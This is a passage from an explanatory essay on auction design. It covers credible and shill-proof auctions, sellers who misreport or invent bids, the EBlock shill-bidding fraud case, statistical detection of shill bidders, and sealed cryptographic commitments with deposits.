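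In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone claims the item. The operator learns nothing about a bidder's value until that bidder claims the item at the current price, and by then she can't use the information against him. The format isn't strategy-proof, because a bidder still has to guess how long he can safely wait. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) studies whether a seller gains from shill bids, a related test on which the Dutch auction also does well.

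A seller who doesn't insist on the highest possible revenue can have all three properties by posting a fixed price and picking at random among the bidders willing to pay it. Each bidder answers once and does best by answering honestly, and the operator has nothing to misreport. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best fixed price is about 58 and brings in 38.5 on average. An optimal auction brings in 41.7, so in this example keeping all three properties means giving up about 8 per cent of revenue.

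Akbarpour and Li don't recommend one format for every purpose. An exchange that has milliseconds to sell an ad can't run many rounds of bidding. Strategy-proofness matters more when bidders are inexperienced or could profit from spying on each other, and credibility matters more when they are anonymous or want to keep their bids private. The ascending auction has the serious drawback of needing many messages, and *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) looks for credible auctions that limit the number. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), cryptographic auctions in which bidders reveal their bids later can combine all three properties under a stronger condition on the distribution of values.

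### When a fake bid pays

An operator who invents a bid in an ascending auction risks losing the sale, so whether the fake bid is profitable depends on the current price.

Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The price has reached 0.6 and one bidder is left, so his value is between 0.6 and 1. If the operator ends the auction, she collects 0.6. If she invents a rival and raises the price to 0.7, the bidder stays only if his value is at least 0.7, which has a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. Her average revenue is then 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. A smaller fake bid of 0.61 also leaves her worse off, with average revenue of about 0.595.

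The calculation changes if there is no reserve and the last rival drops out at 0.3. The remaining bidder's value lies between 0.3 and 1. If the operator invents a bid of 0.5, the bidder stays with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 71 per cent. Her average revenue is then about 0.357, more than the 0.3 she would get honestly, so she has a reason to cheat.

The point where fake bids stop paying depends on what economists call the virtual value. For a bidder with value v, it is

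v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the density of values at that point. The formula comes from weighing a small price rise. If the operator raises the price slightly above v, she gains the increase from everyone with a higher value, a share 1 − F(v) of bidders. She loses the whole sale, worth v, to bidders whose values lie in the narrow band that the price has just passed, and f(v) measures how many of those there are. The rise pays when the virtual value is negative.

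For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1. It is −0.4 at a price of 0.3, zero at 0.5 and 0.2 at 0.6. Learning that the last bidder is still in makes the possible gain and the possible loss more likely in the same proportion. It doesn't change which is larger, so the operator can't profit from what she has learned during the auction.

The best reserve is the price at which the virtual value reaches zero, here 0.5. If the seller publishes that reserve, the price is never in the range where a fake bid is profitable. If she publishes 0.3 instead, the operator will want to invent bids up to 0.5. An ascending auction with a reserve below the optimum therefore isn't credible, even if the seller set it low to be generous. The optimal reserve removes the operator's reason to lie, but it doesn't make the painting cheaper, because it openly charges what the fake bids would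 have collected.

A distribution is regular when the virtual value rises steadily with the bidder's value, so that it crosses zero only once. An irregular case is one where four bidders in five are tourists who would pay about 30 and the fifth is a collector who would pay about 90. A bidder who stays in at 40 must be a collector, so the operator can invent a rival who bids up to 85 with little risk. Akbarpour and Li propose that the operator announce in advance that the price will jump across such a gap.

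The general proof works by contradiction, which avoids checking every possible lie. A bidder's best plan is to stay in until the price reaches their own value, even if the operator makes safe deviations. If one of those deviations raised revenue, the operator could openly adopt it as the new rules, and bidders would behave the same way. The new auction would then earn more than the optimal one, which is impossible. The argument fails for the second-price auction, because bidders would lower their bids if they knew that the operator charged just under the top bid.

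The ascending auction also leaves the operator no gain from misreporting in some cases outside the basic assumptions. If the seller knows that one bidder is probably richer than another, the optimal rules score their bids differently, and the richer one might have to offer 100 to beat a rival's 50. The operator still gains nothing by departing from those rules. Akbarpour and Li's *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (2020) shows that a credible, strategy-proof optimal auction also exists for several items when each bidder wants just one. An example is a sale of a fixed number of licences with a limit on how many can go to existing firms.

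When bidders' values are correlated, so that one bidder's value helps predict another's, a seller can in theory design payments that leave bidders no profit. Each bidder's payment then depends on what the others report, so the operator can raise it by misstating those reports. The supplement shows that adding rounds doesn't generally solve this problem. A modified ascending auction, in which the last bidder may face a final reserve price that depends on the prices at which his rivals dropped out, is still credible. It also brings in the most revenue among auctions in which no bidder regrets taking part honestly once he learns the others' values.

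### A seller with a secret cost

In Akbarpour and Li's model, every bidder knows the optimal reserve. But a house seller or freight broker has a better idea than the bidders of the lowest price she would accept. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible when the seller has such private information.

Their example has two bidders, each of whom values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Parting with the item costs the seller either 0 or 0.7, and only she knows which. If her cost is 0, the optimal rules set a reserve of 1 and allow bids of 1 or 1.67. If it is 0.7, the reserve is 2.

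A seller whose cost is 0 calls the first bidder, quotes a reserve of 1 and receives a bid of 1.67. If she follows the rules, she will earn 1.67 whatever the second bidder does. Instead, she tells the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time his value is 2 and he bids 2. Otherwise he declines and she sells to the first bidder at 1.67, so her average revenue is 1.83. The second bidder has heard only what an honest seller with a high cost would have told him, so he has no reason to object.

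When costs and values can fall anywhere in a range, Banchio and colleagues find that the seller has a profitable safe deviation in practically every auction. If an early bid is high enough, she raises the reserve for the last bidder. If nobody has met the reserve, she lowers it slightly for the last bidder, who bids aggressively because he doesn't know he has no remaining competition. The seller doesn't benefit in the long run, because bidders who expect these tricks bid less from the start.

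Banchio and colleagues prove that no sealed-bid auction, even one that isn't strategy-proof, is both credible and optimal for such a seller. If she treats bidders alike and charges only the winner, her credible sealed-bid options are first-price auctions with a single public list of allowed bids and a right to refuse the highest bid. That right amounts to a secret reserve, and the result may help explain why secret reserves are common. A secret reserve lets the seller reject a low bid but, unlike Amazon's soft reserve, doesn't let her raise the winner's price.

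The choice of allowed bids affects how much the seller earns. In one example, two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.5. If she accepts any bid from 0.625 upwards, her average profit is 0.246. If she also allows bids of exactly 0.5, which she will refuse when her cost is high, her profit rises to 0.263.

The optimal ascending auction remains credible. When the first bidder has stayed in up to some price, the seller can ask the second to beat that price and then return to the first, which she couldn't do in a first-price auction. Because she can let the two compete, she has no reason to risk inflating the reserve price.

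In a Dutch auction, the seller can sometimes gain by deceiving bidders. Suppose that bidders value an item at 1 or 2, the seller's cost is 0.7, and everyone except the last bidder has turned down a price of 2. If the seller offers him the same price, her average profit is 0.65. She can instead pretend to be a low-cost seller with a reserve of 1. The last bidder thinks he still has many rivals, so he claims the item at about 1.8 if his value is 2, and at 1 otherwise, which raises her average profit to 0.70.

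### Public announcements and private deals

The seller can fix the first-price auction by publicly announcing the reserve before she talks to any bidder, so that she can't quote different reserves to different bidders. Banchio and colleagues point out that she could also keep the reserve private if she publicly set a single time for all bids, such as noon on Sunday, as some estate agents do. She would then have to quote every reserve before learning anything from the bids.

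Publishing all the bids and the bidders' names afterwards can make even a second-price auction credible, as long as the operator can't invent bidders. The American telecoms regulator does this after its spectrum auctions, so participants can recompute the prices. However, a seller may want to keep the sale itself quiet, and losing bidders may not want competitors to know what they offered.

Announcing the reserve publicly also doesn't prevent the seller from making a deal with one bidder beforehand. Banchio and colleagues reuse the example with bidders who have values of 1 or 2, but now the seller, whose cost is 0, announces her reserve publicly. Before the announcement, she privately offers the first bidder a choice between bidding 1 and bidding 1.48. If he chooses 1.48, she will announce a reserve of 2 to discourage the other bidder. If the other bidder doesn't meet it, she will secretly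 sell to the first at 1.48.

Suppose the first bidder's value is 2. In an honest auction he would bid 1.67 and win three times out of four, for an average profit of 0.25. Under the deal he wins half the time at 1.48, for an average profit of 0.26. The seller's average revenue rises from 1.67 to 1.74. If the first bidder's value is 1, he chooses the lower bid and the auction proceeds as normal. The second bidder is worse off, but he can't tell that the announced reserve was part of a deal.

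An auction is strongly credible if it is credible and also rules out deals that benefit the seller and a single bidder and that the other bidders can't detect. The optimal ascending auction meets this definition, but the first-price auction can fail to, even with public announcements. The definition assumes that the seller approaches one bidder before any bids arrive. It doesn't cover an operator who reads the bids first and then passes information to a favored bidder, so it doesn't rule out practices like Google's Last Look.

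### Bidders who would pay more than they bid

The first-price auction is credible because a winner who bid 67 for a painting would refuse to pay 95. Sornwanee (2026), in *Very Credible Auction*, questions whether he would refuse. If the painting is worth 100 to him, he would rather buy it at 95 than go without it. The operator might approach him again under another name, or long after his bid, when his original limit no longer seems relevant.

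In Sornwanee's model, bidders send private messages to the operator, who then chooses one bidder and offers him the item at a price she sets. He can accept or refuse this single offer. In the painting example, the operator knows that bidders in a first-price auction offer two-thirds of their values, so when she sees a bid of 67, she multiplies it by 1.5 and asks for 100. The winner makes no profit, so bidders no longer have a reason to bid two-thirds of their values. Sornwanee concludes that the first-price auction is credible but not what he calls "very credible".

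When the model has only one bidder, and his value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the operator always asks for 0.5, whatever he has told her. Whatever his value, the bidder would want to send a message that lowered the price, so the operator would learn nothing from it that she could use against him.

This matters less where terms of sale bind the operator. In a saleroom, they entitle the winner to the item at his bid, so an operator who demanded more would be openly breaking them. Sornwanee has in mind digital platforms that collect information from users and later use it to set prices elsewhere, where such terms may not exist. The paper is a short theoretical preprint that gives no evidence on how often platforms do this. It also doesn't analyse the ascending auction, which seems less vulnerable because the operator learns less about what the last bidder would pay. In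 the earlier example, an operator who knows only that this bidder would pay at least 0.6 has no better final offer than 0.6.

### How sellers and buyers behave in the laboratory

In theory, a seller who can cheat in a second-price auction should always charge the full winning bid, and buyers should expect this and bid exactly as they would in a first-price auction. Dianat and Freer tested this prediction in an experiment. Sellers took an average of 60 per cent of the gap between the highest and second-highest bids.

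The three main versions had 285 participants in total: first-price, second-price with an enforced price, and second-price with a seller who could cheat. Each buyer's value was a random whole number from 0 to 100. In all three versions, a participant acted as seller and received the revenue, even when the seller had nothing to decide, so that generosity towards a human seller couldn't explain differences in the bids. Another 72 people took part in the version without a stated pricing rule.

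In theory, each of two buyers should bid half his value, both in the first-price auction and in the auction where the seller can cheat. Buyers bid more than half their value in 86 per cent of cases in the first-price auction and in 89 per cent when the seller could cheat. Overbidding is common in auction experiments, so comparing bids across versions is more informative than comparing them with theory. When Dianat and Freer removed the pricing rule, buyers bid about 75 per cent of their values, almost the same as in the first-price auction.

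The seller's average revenue was 36 tokens when the second price was enforced, 53 when the seller could cheat, and 50 in the first-price auction. The theory predicts 33 in all three. Sellers gained from cheating, at least over ten rounds among strangers, because buyers didn't lower their bids enough to cancel out the overcharging. In the last five rounds, the difference in revenue between the auction with cheating and the first-price auction wasn't statistically significant.

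Sellers chose the higher bidder in 476 of 480 auctions, and the share of items going to the buyer who valued them most was similar across the three versions. On average, the 23 sellers who always overcharged took 91 per cent of the gap, while the 22 who sometimes overcharged took 77 per cent when they did. Widening the gap by 10 tokens made overcharging 4 percentage points more likely.

Dianat and Freer also gave participants a separate task in which they could earn more by misreporting a number they had seen on a screen. Of the 48 sellers, 43 reported it truthfully, but 45 overcharged a buyer at least once. Perhaps naming a high price felt less like lying than reporting a false number. The 43 truthful sellers took 33 percentage points less of the gap than the other five, but this is weak evidence because the second group is so small.

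The experiment shows that many people cheat when a second-price auction lets them. It didn't include an ascending auction, so it doesn't test whether the risk of losing the sale would stop them from inventing a bid of 0.7 when the price is 0.6.

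## Can shill bids be deterred by the rules or caught in the bid record?

A shill bid needs a name, an account and an entry in the record, whereas an operator who misreports a bid only has to state a number. Other bidders may also see the shill bid and react. Auction designers look for rules under which the seller gains nothing from shill bids, and investigators search bidding histories for traces of them.

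### Software that bid in dealers' names

In a recent American case involving used cars, staff at an online auction platform ("Company A" in the court papers) conspired with staff at another business, Company B, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. Company A's staff gave Company B special access to the site so that it could read other users' confidential bids. The two companies agreed on the most that either would bid for certain cars, which kept down the prices they paid. They then relisted the cars and bid them up, using software they had commissioned to place shill bids automatically. The software bid under the names of real dealerships without their consent, so a buyer who looked up a rival bidder would have found a genuine car dealer.

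The auction firm EBlock bought Company A's assets in November 2020. It did not know about the scheme at the time, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. EBlock Corporation* (2026). EBlock learned of it around 21 January 2021 and took steps to stop it, but employees it had inherited continued the scheme until about February 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower in Bid Rigging Gets DOJ’s First $1 Million Reward* (2026) traces the conspiracy back to 2015, citing court filings.

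In January 2026 EBlock agreed to pay a criminal fine of $3.28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company meets their terms. The informant whose report led to the charges received $1 million. The scheme had run for years before the sale, and the new owner knew about it but took roughly another year to end it.

An Ohio indictment of February 2026 also concerns invented bidders. It alleges the use of false bidder profiles on 760 items.

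### Fake bids in the saleroom

New York City used to let auctioneers call out fake bids, known as chandelier bids, only below the seller's secret reserve. If the reserve for a painting is 60 and the only real bidder has offered 40, the auctioneer can call an imaginary 50 to coax him up to 60. This doesn't deprive the bidder of a lower price, since the seller would have refused 40. Above the reserve, a fake bid can make him pay more for a painting he would have won anyway. The city repealed the restriction in 2022, according to *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2026), though the major houses said they would keep to the old rule. Christie's conditions of sale in New York, quoted in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, let the auctioneer move the bidding "backwards or forwards" at will.

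American law regulates bids by the seller mainly through disclosure. Section 2-328 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, lets a seller bid if she gives notice that she reserves the right to. Bidders can allow for an announced right to bid, much as they allow for a secret reserve. If she bids without notice, the buyer can cancel the purchase or take the goods at the last good-faith bid. This remedy is generous, but the buyer first has to discover the seller's bids.

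### The estimate for eBay Motors

eBay prohibits shill bidding altogether, but *Shill-Proof Auctions* cites a finding that nearly 10 per cent of all bidders on eBay Motors, the site's car section, are shills. The figure comes from Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?*, who studied Toyotas listed between June 2008 and March 2009. They had no confessions, court records or internet addresses to identify anyone as a shill, so they inferred it from the way people bid.

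Chen and colleagues first had to tell the bidders apart, because eBay showed only the first and last characters of most user names. They treated two entries with the same visible characters as one person if the feedback ratings and bidding habits were similar enough. They tested this method on 1,691 bidders whose full user names were visible and identified 81 per cent of them correctly. In total they counted 52,685 bidders.

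They then measured seven habits. Following earlier research, they assumed that a shill:

- bids mostly in one seller's auctions
- places a large share of the bids in a listing
- rarely wins
- responds quickly to other bids
- raises the price by the smallest possible amount
- joins early
- stops well before the end

Chen and colleagues used principal component analysis to condense these measures into three scores, then used a clustering program to sort the bidders into four groups on each score. They classed a bidder as a shill if he fell into the lowest group on at least two scores. They classed 8.85 per cent of bidders as shills, and 22.2 per cent of listings had at least one such bidder.

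One of the paper's examples has two suspicious bidders for a car. The first entered $750 at the start, and the second pushed the price up to $520 in rapid $5 steps. The first bidder later returned with five more bids in steps of $50 and lost to someone who paid $1,055. The method flags only the second bidder, because the first started high and was still bidding late, when a shill would risk winning the car.

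The signs are plausible, but the percentages depend on judgement calls. For one of the three scores, one standard criterion gave eight or more groups and another gave only one, so Chen and colleagues settled on four. A different choice might have produced a different share of shills.

They also estimate that sellers who use shills start the bidding lower by 8 per cent of a car's guidebook value and sell the car for 5.5 per cent of that value more, a gain of $550 on a $10,000 car. Some of this difference may come from the method itself, since a low opening price also encourages honest bidders to make many small, early bids.

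### Rules under which a shill bid doesn't pay

A shill bid works like a reserve price that the seller sets late, so its value to her depends on what she has learned by then. *Shill-Proof Auctions* defines two levels of protection accordingly. In its model, the number of bidders is fixed, and each may be real or a shill working for the seller. Real bidders can't tell who is a shill, while the shills know one another and see every earlier bid.

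An auction is weakly shill-proof if it has an equilibrium in which the seller gains nothing on average from shill bids. In that equilibrium, her shills bid as real bidders would if the item were worth nothing to them. An auction is strongly shill-proof if she gains nothing from shill bids even when she knows exactly how much every real bidder would pay. An ascending auction with the optimal reserve price is only weakly shill-proof. If the seller knows only that one real bidder remains, she does best to let the auction end, but if she knows he would pay up to 100, she can use a shill to bid 99.

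This knowledge does not help a shill in a Dutch auction. As the price falls, a shill can only claim the item, which ends the auction and earns the seller nothing. *Shill-Proof Auctions* proves that, when bidders can see all earlier actions, the Dutch auction with the best reserve is the only optimal auction that is strongly shill-proof.

The proof begins with a single real bidder whose value the seller knows. The seller's shills will bid whatever raises the bidder's payment the most while still letting him win, so the auction can remove the gain from shilling only if his payment depends on his own bid alone. In any public format other than the Dutch auction, though, a bidder can at some point show interest without ending the sale. Later bidders respond, either because they have to beat that bid or because they expect more competition and shade their bids less. For some combinations of values,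 the seller then gains by having a shill show interest.

For example, if bidders in a first-price auction announce their bids in turn, a shill can announce 95 just before the turn of a bidder who would pay 100. If the bids are sealed, the fake bid influences nobody. The uniqueness result excludes sealed first-price auctions because they aren't public.

Some sellers need to sell even at a low price. If they run an ascending auction without a reserve, it is no longer even weakly shill-proof, because they can use fake bids in place of the reserve. A Dutch auction without a reserve is still weakly shill-proof, and so is a hybrid that opens at what would have been the best reserve, then lets the price rise if anyone bids and fall if nobody does. The Honolulu-Sydney fish auctions work roughly like this. *Shill-Proof Auctions* doesn't claim that their organisers had shills in mind, but fish sellers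 do want to clear their stock, and the bidders are all in one place.

These results assume independent values. In an art auction, one person's interest may make a painting more attractive to others. An auctioneer might then gain from chandelier bids even with a well-chosen reserve.

### Why one round isn't enough

Ascending auctions are slow, but the seller can shorten them by stopping at some price and asking the remaining bidders for sealed second-price bids. If the stopping price is high enough and very high values are rare enough, this version is also weakly shill-proof. To bid in the sealed round, a shill has to stay in during the ascending round, where he may end up winning.

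*Shill-Proof Auctions* proves that an optimal auction can have any two of these three properties, but not all three: each bidder acts only once, the rules are strategy-proof, and the auction is weakly shill-proof. A seller who wants an optimal auction that is both strategy-proof and weakly shill-proof therefore can't run it in a single round.

To see the conflict, suppose everyone who acts after a certain bidder is a shill. The shills would choose the bids that made him pay the most, so his price can't depend on later bids. It can't depend on his own bid either, because the rules are strategy-proof. His price can therefore depend only on earlier bids, so it is already fixed when he acts. If he is willing to pay it, he should bid as high as he can, whether the painting is worth 70 or 100 to him. The operator then can't tell those two cases apart, but an optimal auction has to, because it must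 sell to the bidder with the highest value.

This extends Akbarpour and Li's trilemma to auctions in which bidders act in turn and learn something about the earlier bids. Akbarpour and Li's operator can tell each bidder something different, whereas a shill's bid becomes part of the same auction for everyone. Among optimal auctions, every strongly shill-proof auction is credible, and every credible auction is weakly shill-proof.

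The first implication holds because, if an auction isn't credible, the operator can raise the winner's payment with a lie that has an innocent explanation, namely a set of rival bids that would have led to the same price. When the winner is the only real bidder, the seller's shills can place exactly those bids, so the auction isn't strongly shill-proof. The second holds because, if shills can raise the seller's average revenue, the operator could earn at least as much by telling the real bidders about those bids without anyone placing them, so the auction isn't credible.

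Neither implication holds in reverse. The ascending auction is credible but not strongly shill-proof. The shortened version can be weakly shill-proof without being credible, because an operator who has opened the final sealed bids can report a false bid just below the highest one.

### One auction, two equilibria

Weak shill-proofness is a property of an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs that nobody has a reason to abandon. *Shill-Proof Auctions* raised the possibility that the same auction could have one equilibrium with shill bids and another without them, but gave no example. Marsh (2026) constructs an example in *Coexistence of Shill-Proof and Non-Shill-Proof Equilibria in a Public Auction*.

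Three bidders act in turn, and each is equally likely to be real or a shill. The first can pass, bid low or bid high. A high bid wins immediately at a price of 4. If he passes, the second bidder can buy for 2.5, and if he refuses, the third can buy for 2.4. If the first bids low, the second chooses among three replies:

| Second bidder's reply | Price offered to the third | If the third refuses |
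|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3.2 | First bidder wins and pays 1.7 |
| Low | 3.2 | Second bidder wins and pays 3 |
| High | 8 | Second bidder wins and pays 3.5 |

If the second bidder bids high, he pays 0.5 more when he wins but is less likely to lose the item to the third bidder. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the third bidder is to be real. If the item is worth 5.1 to the second bidder and he puts that chance at 50 per cent, he earns 1.58 on average from a low bid and 1.52 from a high one, so he bids low. If he puts it at 69 per cent, he earns 1.37 from a low bid and 1.49 from a high one, so he bids high.

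In the equilibrium without shill bids, a shill in first position always passes. The second bidder therefore learns nothing about the third from a low first bid, and the second bidder's estimate stays at 50 per cent. In the other equilibrium, the shill bids low exactly when both later bidders are real. Real bidders expect this, so a low first bid raises the second bidder's estimate to 69 per cent.

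Each pattern sustains itself. When both later bidders are real, a shill who passes earns the seller 2.47 on average. A shill who bids low earns her less (2.44) if the second bidder's estimate is 50 per cent, but more (2.69) if it is 69 per cent.

Marsh designed this auction to make the point. The example shows that bidders can't always tell from the rules alone whether the seller has a reason to shill, because the answer may depend on the bidders' own beliefs. The auction is neither optimal nor efficient, so it doesn't show that the Dutch or ascending auction has a second equilibrium.

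*Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) covers markets in which buyers have budgets and scale down their bids to stay within them. It shows that adding fake buyers can't raise revenue in the equilibrium that earns the platform the most, provided the rules break ties in a suitable way.

### Fake names that never bid

*Shill-Proof Auctions* assumes a fixed number of bidders, so a shill can influence the others only by bidding. Zeng lets the number of real buyers vary at random and lets anyone create extra identities for free, so the number of registered bidders can itself affect bids. In a first-price auction where values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a bidder who values the painting at 100 offers about 67 if he thinks there are three bidders, but 90 if he thinks there are ten. A seller who adds seven fake bidders to three real ones therefore gains even if none of the fake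 bidders makes a serious bid.

Zeng calls an auction lit if it reveals the number of bidders and dark if it hides that number. Buyers can exploit lit auctions too. In a lit all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, a buyer can add fake bidders to discourage real rivals from bidding much. An auction is identity-compatible for the seller or for buyers if that side can't profit from using extra identities.

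An optimal lit auction cannot both protect bidders against a seller who knows their values and ensure that nobody ends up worse off than by staying away. Zeng proves that it also cannot combine that protection with a guarantee that buyers gain nothing on average from using extra identities.

The dark first-price auction with the best reserve price meets all of these requirements, and it is essentially the only optimal dark auction that does. A fake bid can't raise the winner's payment because he pays his own bid, and fake registrations can't make him bid more because he never learns how many bidders have registered. If the seller has to reveal the number of bidders, then under slightly stricter conditions her best option is to post a fixed price and give up the extra revenue from competition.

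Whether an auction should be public therefore depends on how easily the seller can add fake bidders. The public Dutch auction suits a room where bidders can count one another, while a website where anyone can open ten accounts is closer to Zeng's model. But bidders in a concealed auction know even less about what the operator is doing. Sealing the bids cryptographically doesn't prevent shill bidding, because the seller can also seal fake bids.

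Zeng points out that buyers respond to an auction in which shilling is profitable, so such an auction won't necessarily earn the seller more. Any equilibrium outcome of an auction with multiple identities can also be achieved by a dark auction in which nobody gains from using more than one identity.

### Testing detectors on proven shills

Many existing auctions don't use these formats, so platforms and researchers also look for shills in the bidding record. Testing a detector properly requires a list of confirmed shills, which outside researchers rarely have. Only the platform can see users' addresses and phone numbers, but its commission rises with the price, so it can profit from shill bids. Sellers can also bid through friends or hired professionals, and without a confession it is hard to prove that a bidder didn't want the item.

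Researchers have therefore often tested detectors on simulated bids, or on bidders they had already classed as shills because of their behaviour. The second approach is nearly circular, because the detector looks for much the same behaviour that was used to class the bidders. A few researchers have placed shill bids in their own auctions. In one experiment described by Chen and colleagues, Engelberg and Williams sold pairs of baseball tickets and raised the average price from $73.79 to $76.65 by shilling. *Shill Bidder's Behavior in a Second-Price Online Auction* (Herzog, 2014) reports that Engelberg and Williams accidentally won 7 of the 30 auctions.

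Herzog found evidence of real shills in a data leak. In December 2013 he noticed that the Swiss auction site ricardo.ch was sending users' names, addresses and phone numbers to anyone who browsed it, although the browser didn't display them. He recorded the data until April 2014 and then alerted the company, which closed the leak within hours. When a seller and a bidder shared a phone number, or both a surname and an address, he counted the bidder as a shill. He found shill bids in 5,799 auctions, or 0.34 per cent of the total. This is a minimum, because his method couldn't detect a seller who used a friend's account.

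The proven shills did not all bid in the same way, and most of their behaviour fitted none of the shilling strategies defined in earlier research. Herzog therefore added looser versions of two of those strategies. With these included, about two-fifths of the bids came from sellers who kept outbidding the leader, about a fifth fitted a strategy of creeping towards the leader's hidden maximum and stopping short of it, and a quarter still fitted no strategy.

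Herzog used these cases to test a shill score by Trevathan and Read, which combines six of the seven habits that Chen and colleagues later measured. He made the task easier by including only sellers who had used shills. He flagged each seller's highest-scoring bidder and caught 215 shills, 15 per cent of those in the sample. He also flagged 1,040 honest bidders, under 2 per cent of all honest bidders but almost five times the number of shills he caught. A second detector, by Engelberg and Williams, was reliable only on a narrow selection of event tickets.

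Either large or small price increases can be a sign of shill bidding. For *Cyber-Shilling in Automobile Auctions* (2015), Grether, Porter and Shum varied the amounts by which bidders could raise the price on a used-car site. In Texas, but not in New York, they found seven bidders who seemed to be working for sellers. Chen and colleagues report that these bidders usually raised the price in large jumps, whereas small jumps are the warning sign in the eBay Motors method.

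A platform that could identify shills may still not punish them. The rules of ricardo.ch called for a warning after the first offence and a ban after the second. Herzog counted 1,382 bidders who had placed shill bids, 45 per cent of them in more than one auction. By the end of April 2014, only 10 per cent of these bidders' accounts had been suspended or closed, and he couldn't tell whether shilling was the reason.

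### How many flagged bidders are shills?

A fairly accurate detector can still flag many honest people if most bidders are honest. Suppose that 9 per cent of bidders are shills, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of shills and 5 per cent of honest bidders. Out of 1,000 bidders, it flags 81 of the 90 shills and about 46 of the 910 honest bidders. The share of flagged bidders who are shills is

(0.09 × 0.90) / (0.09 × 0.90 + 0.91 × 0.05) = 0.64.

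Of the flagged bidders, 64 per cent are shills, so more than a third are honest. If only 1 per cent of all bidders were shills, they would make up 15 per cent of those flagged.

This calculation treats 9 per cent as the true share of shills, but in the eBay Motors study it is the share of bidders the method flagged. Nobody knows how often the method was wrong. If it had the error rates in this example, about 4.7 per cent of bidders would be shills, and slightly more than half of the flagged bidders would be honest.

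Counting listings instead of bidders magnifies the errors. If six honest people bid on a car and the detector has a separate 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will flag at least one of them in about 26 per cent of such listings. A site with no shills could therefore appear to have them in about a quarter of its auctions. This makes the figure of 22 per cent for eBay Motors listings hard to interpret.

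The number of false alarms a platform can accept depends on what it does about the bidders it flags. An honest bidder loses little if the platform compares his phone number and payment details with the seller's, but much more if it closes his account.

These detectors also assume that all of an account's bids come from one person. Company A's software bid in the names of real dealers, so the history of any dealer who also bid there himself would have mixed his own bids with the fake ones. The platform's staff were in the best position to check where each bid came from, and some of them had commissioned the software.

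## Can sealed commitments stop an operator from inventing bids?

Detection methods look for fake bids after the operator or seller has placed them. Cryptographic commitments make everyone, including the operator, fix their bids before anyone can read them. But an operator can still seal as many fake bids as she likes and later refuse to open the inconvenient ones. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) adds a penalty for every bid that stays sealed. For many distributions of values, the resulting auction is optimal, strategy-proof and credible. It thus escapes Akbarpour and Li's trilemma, but it needs a second round.

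### How a commitment works

A commitment is the cryptographic version of a sealed envelope. The bidder's computer combines his bid with a long random number and sends out the result, a string of characters. To open the commitment, he reveals the bid and the random number. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same string.

A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about the bid from the string. This requires the random number, because without it the operator could run the calculation on every price from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matched. A commitment is binding if the bidder can't find a different bid that produces the same string, so he can't commit to 100 and later claim to have bid 71. In the schemes Ferreira and Weinberg consider, finding such a bid would take more computing power than anybody has. They call their auction "computationally credible"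 because an operator with unlimited computing power could still cheat.

The commitment should also be non-malleable, which means nobody can turn it into a commitment to a related bid. In the Pedersen scheme, a standard one, the commitment to a bid b is g^b × h^r, where g and h are public and r is the random number. An operator who divides this by g gets a valid commitment to b − 1 without knowing b. When the bidder opens his commitment to show 100, she also learns r and can open hers to show 99. She has overcharged him as she did with the painting, and the cryptography appears to confirm the price. Ferreira and Weinberg note that combining the scheme with suitable digital signatures prevents this.

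### A ladder of fake bids

The simplest protocol has two rounds. In the first, each bidder sends the operator a commitment, and she forwards all the commitments to all the bidders. In the second, the bidders open their commitments, she forwards the openings, and the second-price rule determines the winner and the price.

If the operator had to open every fake bid, she would gain nothing from making them. She has to choose them before she sees any real bids, so the highest fake bid would work like a reserve price, and the seller has already set the best reserve.

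A sealed-commitment protocol needs a rule for commitments that nobody opens. If an unopened commitment cancelled the sale, a saboteur or a lost internet connection could stop any auction. Restarting the auction would be worse, because the operator would already have read the honest bids. The obvious rule is to ignore unopened bids, but the operator can exploit it.

Suppose the real bids for the painting are again 100, 70 and 40. In the first round, the operator adds eleven commitments from invented bidders, at every multiple of 10 from 50 to 150. After the real bidders have opened theirs, she opens the fakes from 50 to 90 and withholds the six from 100 upwards. The winner pays 90 instead of 70. With fakes at every whole number, he would pay 99. She doesn't have to guess his bid, because one of her fakes is bound to be just below it. The bidders see six unopened commitments, but these could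 have come from people who lost their connection.

### Putting a price on silence

Ferreira and Weinberg's Deferred Revelation Auction changes what happens to unopened bids. They describe the penalty as a fine. Later versions collect it in advance as collateral, a deposit that the bidder loses if he doesn't open his commitment. When all bidders' values come from the same regular distribution, the auction works like this:

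1. The seller announces the reserve price and the deposit.
2. Each bidder sends the operator a commitment to his bid, along with the deposit.
3. The operator forwards every commitment to every bidder.
4. Each bidder opens his commitment by sending her the bid and the random number.
5. The operator forwards the openings, and the bidders check them against the commitments.
6. The highest opened bid wins if it exceeds the reserve. The winner pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve, whichever is higher.
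7. Bidders who opened their commitments get their deposits back. The winner receives the deposits of those who didn't.

The winner receives the forfeited deposits because an operator who kept them would be paying the penalties for her invented bids to herself. Honest bidders have no reason to keep their bids sealed, since a bidder who has bid his true value can't win at a loss.

In the painting example, with a deposit of 50 per bid, the operator would lose 300 on her six withheld bids to gain 20. But she might do better with fewer fakes. Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The best reserve is 50, and an honest sale brings in 25 on average. The operator commits to two fake bids, 60 and 90.

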